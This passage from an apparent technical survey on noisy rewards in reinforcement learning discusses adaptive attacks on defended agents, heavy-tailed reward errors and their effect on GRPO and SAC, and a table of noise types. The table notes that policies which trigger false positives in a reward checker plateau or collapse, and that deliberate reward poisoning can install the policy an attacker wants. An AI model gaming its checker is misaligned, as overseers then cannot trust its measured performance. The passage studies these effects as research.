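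The evidence for defences that change the agent is weaker. Xu and colleagues describe a robust algorithm from 2021 whose guarantee relies on strong assumptions. Its developers tested it against an attack that was not very effective, and Xu and colleagues warn that such tests can give a false sense of security. Similarly, Sasnauskas and colleagues found that an attacker that adapted to their in-context agents removed most of the benefit of adversarial training.

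### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors can also have a zero mean but occasionally be enormous, for example when a sensor briefly fails. If very large errors are common enough, their distribution has a heavy tail and infinite variance. As with other zero-mean noise, the best policy stays the same, but finding it takes much longer.

With ordinary noise, the typical error of an average over $n$ rewards shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. If the noise is heavy-tailed, and the chance of noise larger than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-1.5}$, the typical error of the average shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$. Reducing it by a factor of 10 then takes 1,000 times as many rewards instead of 100. An average of a million rewards with noise from a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, is as unreliable as a single reward.

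When one reward contains a huge error, GRPO limits the size of the update but loses nearly all of the true signal in that group. For example, if two of eight responses are right and an error of 100 is added to the reward of one wrong response, the standard deviation of the rewards rises from 0.43 to about 33. The difference in advantage between the right responses and the other wrong ones then drops from 2.31 to 0.03. In SAC, a huge error in the replay pool can distort the critics each time it is sampled. Clipping the rewards removes extreme values but can introduce bias, so taking the median of several averages is often safer.

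The control experiments with Gaussian or uniform noise do not test any of this. Their errors rarely exceed a few standard deviations, so a policy that copes with them may still fail when errors have heavy tails.

### Types of noise and their effects

The table compares training under each kind of noise with clean training, where both policies face the true reward in the test.

| Noise during training | Effect on the clean test | Strength of evidence |
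|---|---|---|
| Small zero-mean noise throughout | No consistent change; a possible gain on Hopper | Weak for a gain: few seeds or a single clean baseline |
| Zero-mean noise that fades early | Higher scores in simulated control | Moderate: 36 of 36 comparisons, but one research group |
| Zero-mean noise that is large relative to the reward | Lower scores | Good for a few simulated robots |
| Heavy-tailed noise | Much slower learning, so probably lower scores | Mathematical argument only |
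| Random flips, J above zero | Usually a few points lower after a fixed amount of training, sometimes much more | Good: several groups and models |
| Rewards unrelated to correctness, J = 0 | Worse than clean training; often no learning, but large gains over the untrained model in some cases | Good for the outcomes; the cause of the gains is disputed |
| Random flips, J below zero | Near-total loss of accuracy | Moderate: theory and one experiment with five runs |
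| Rejection of right answers in certain formats | Delay, with a small loss or none | Moderate: mostly one arithmetic task |
| False positives that the policy can trigger | Plateau or collapse | Good: controlled tests and several natural cases |
| False positives with no general trigger | Almost no change | Weak: one study of programming tests |
| Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes | 1.5 to 9.8 points lower | Moderate: one model, several mathematics tests |
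| Human errors in reference answers | 5.7% to 12.1% lower | Moderate: five models, one dataset |
| Deliberate poisoning | Poor performance, or the policy that the attacker wants | Good: proofs for small problems and tests on standard algorithms |
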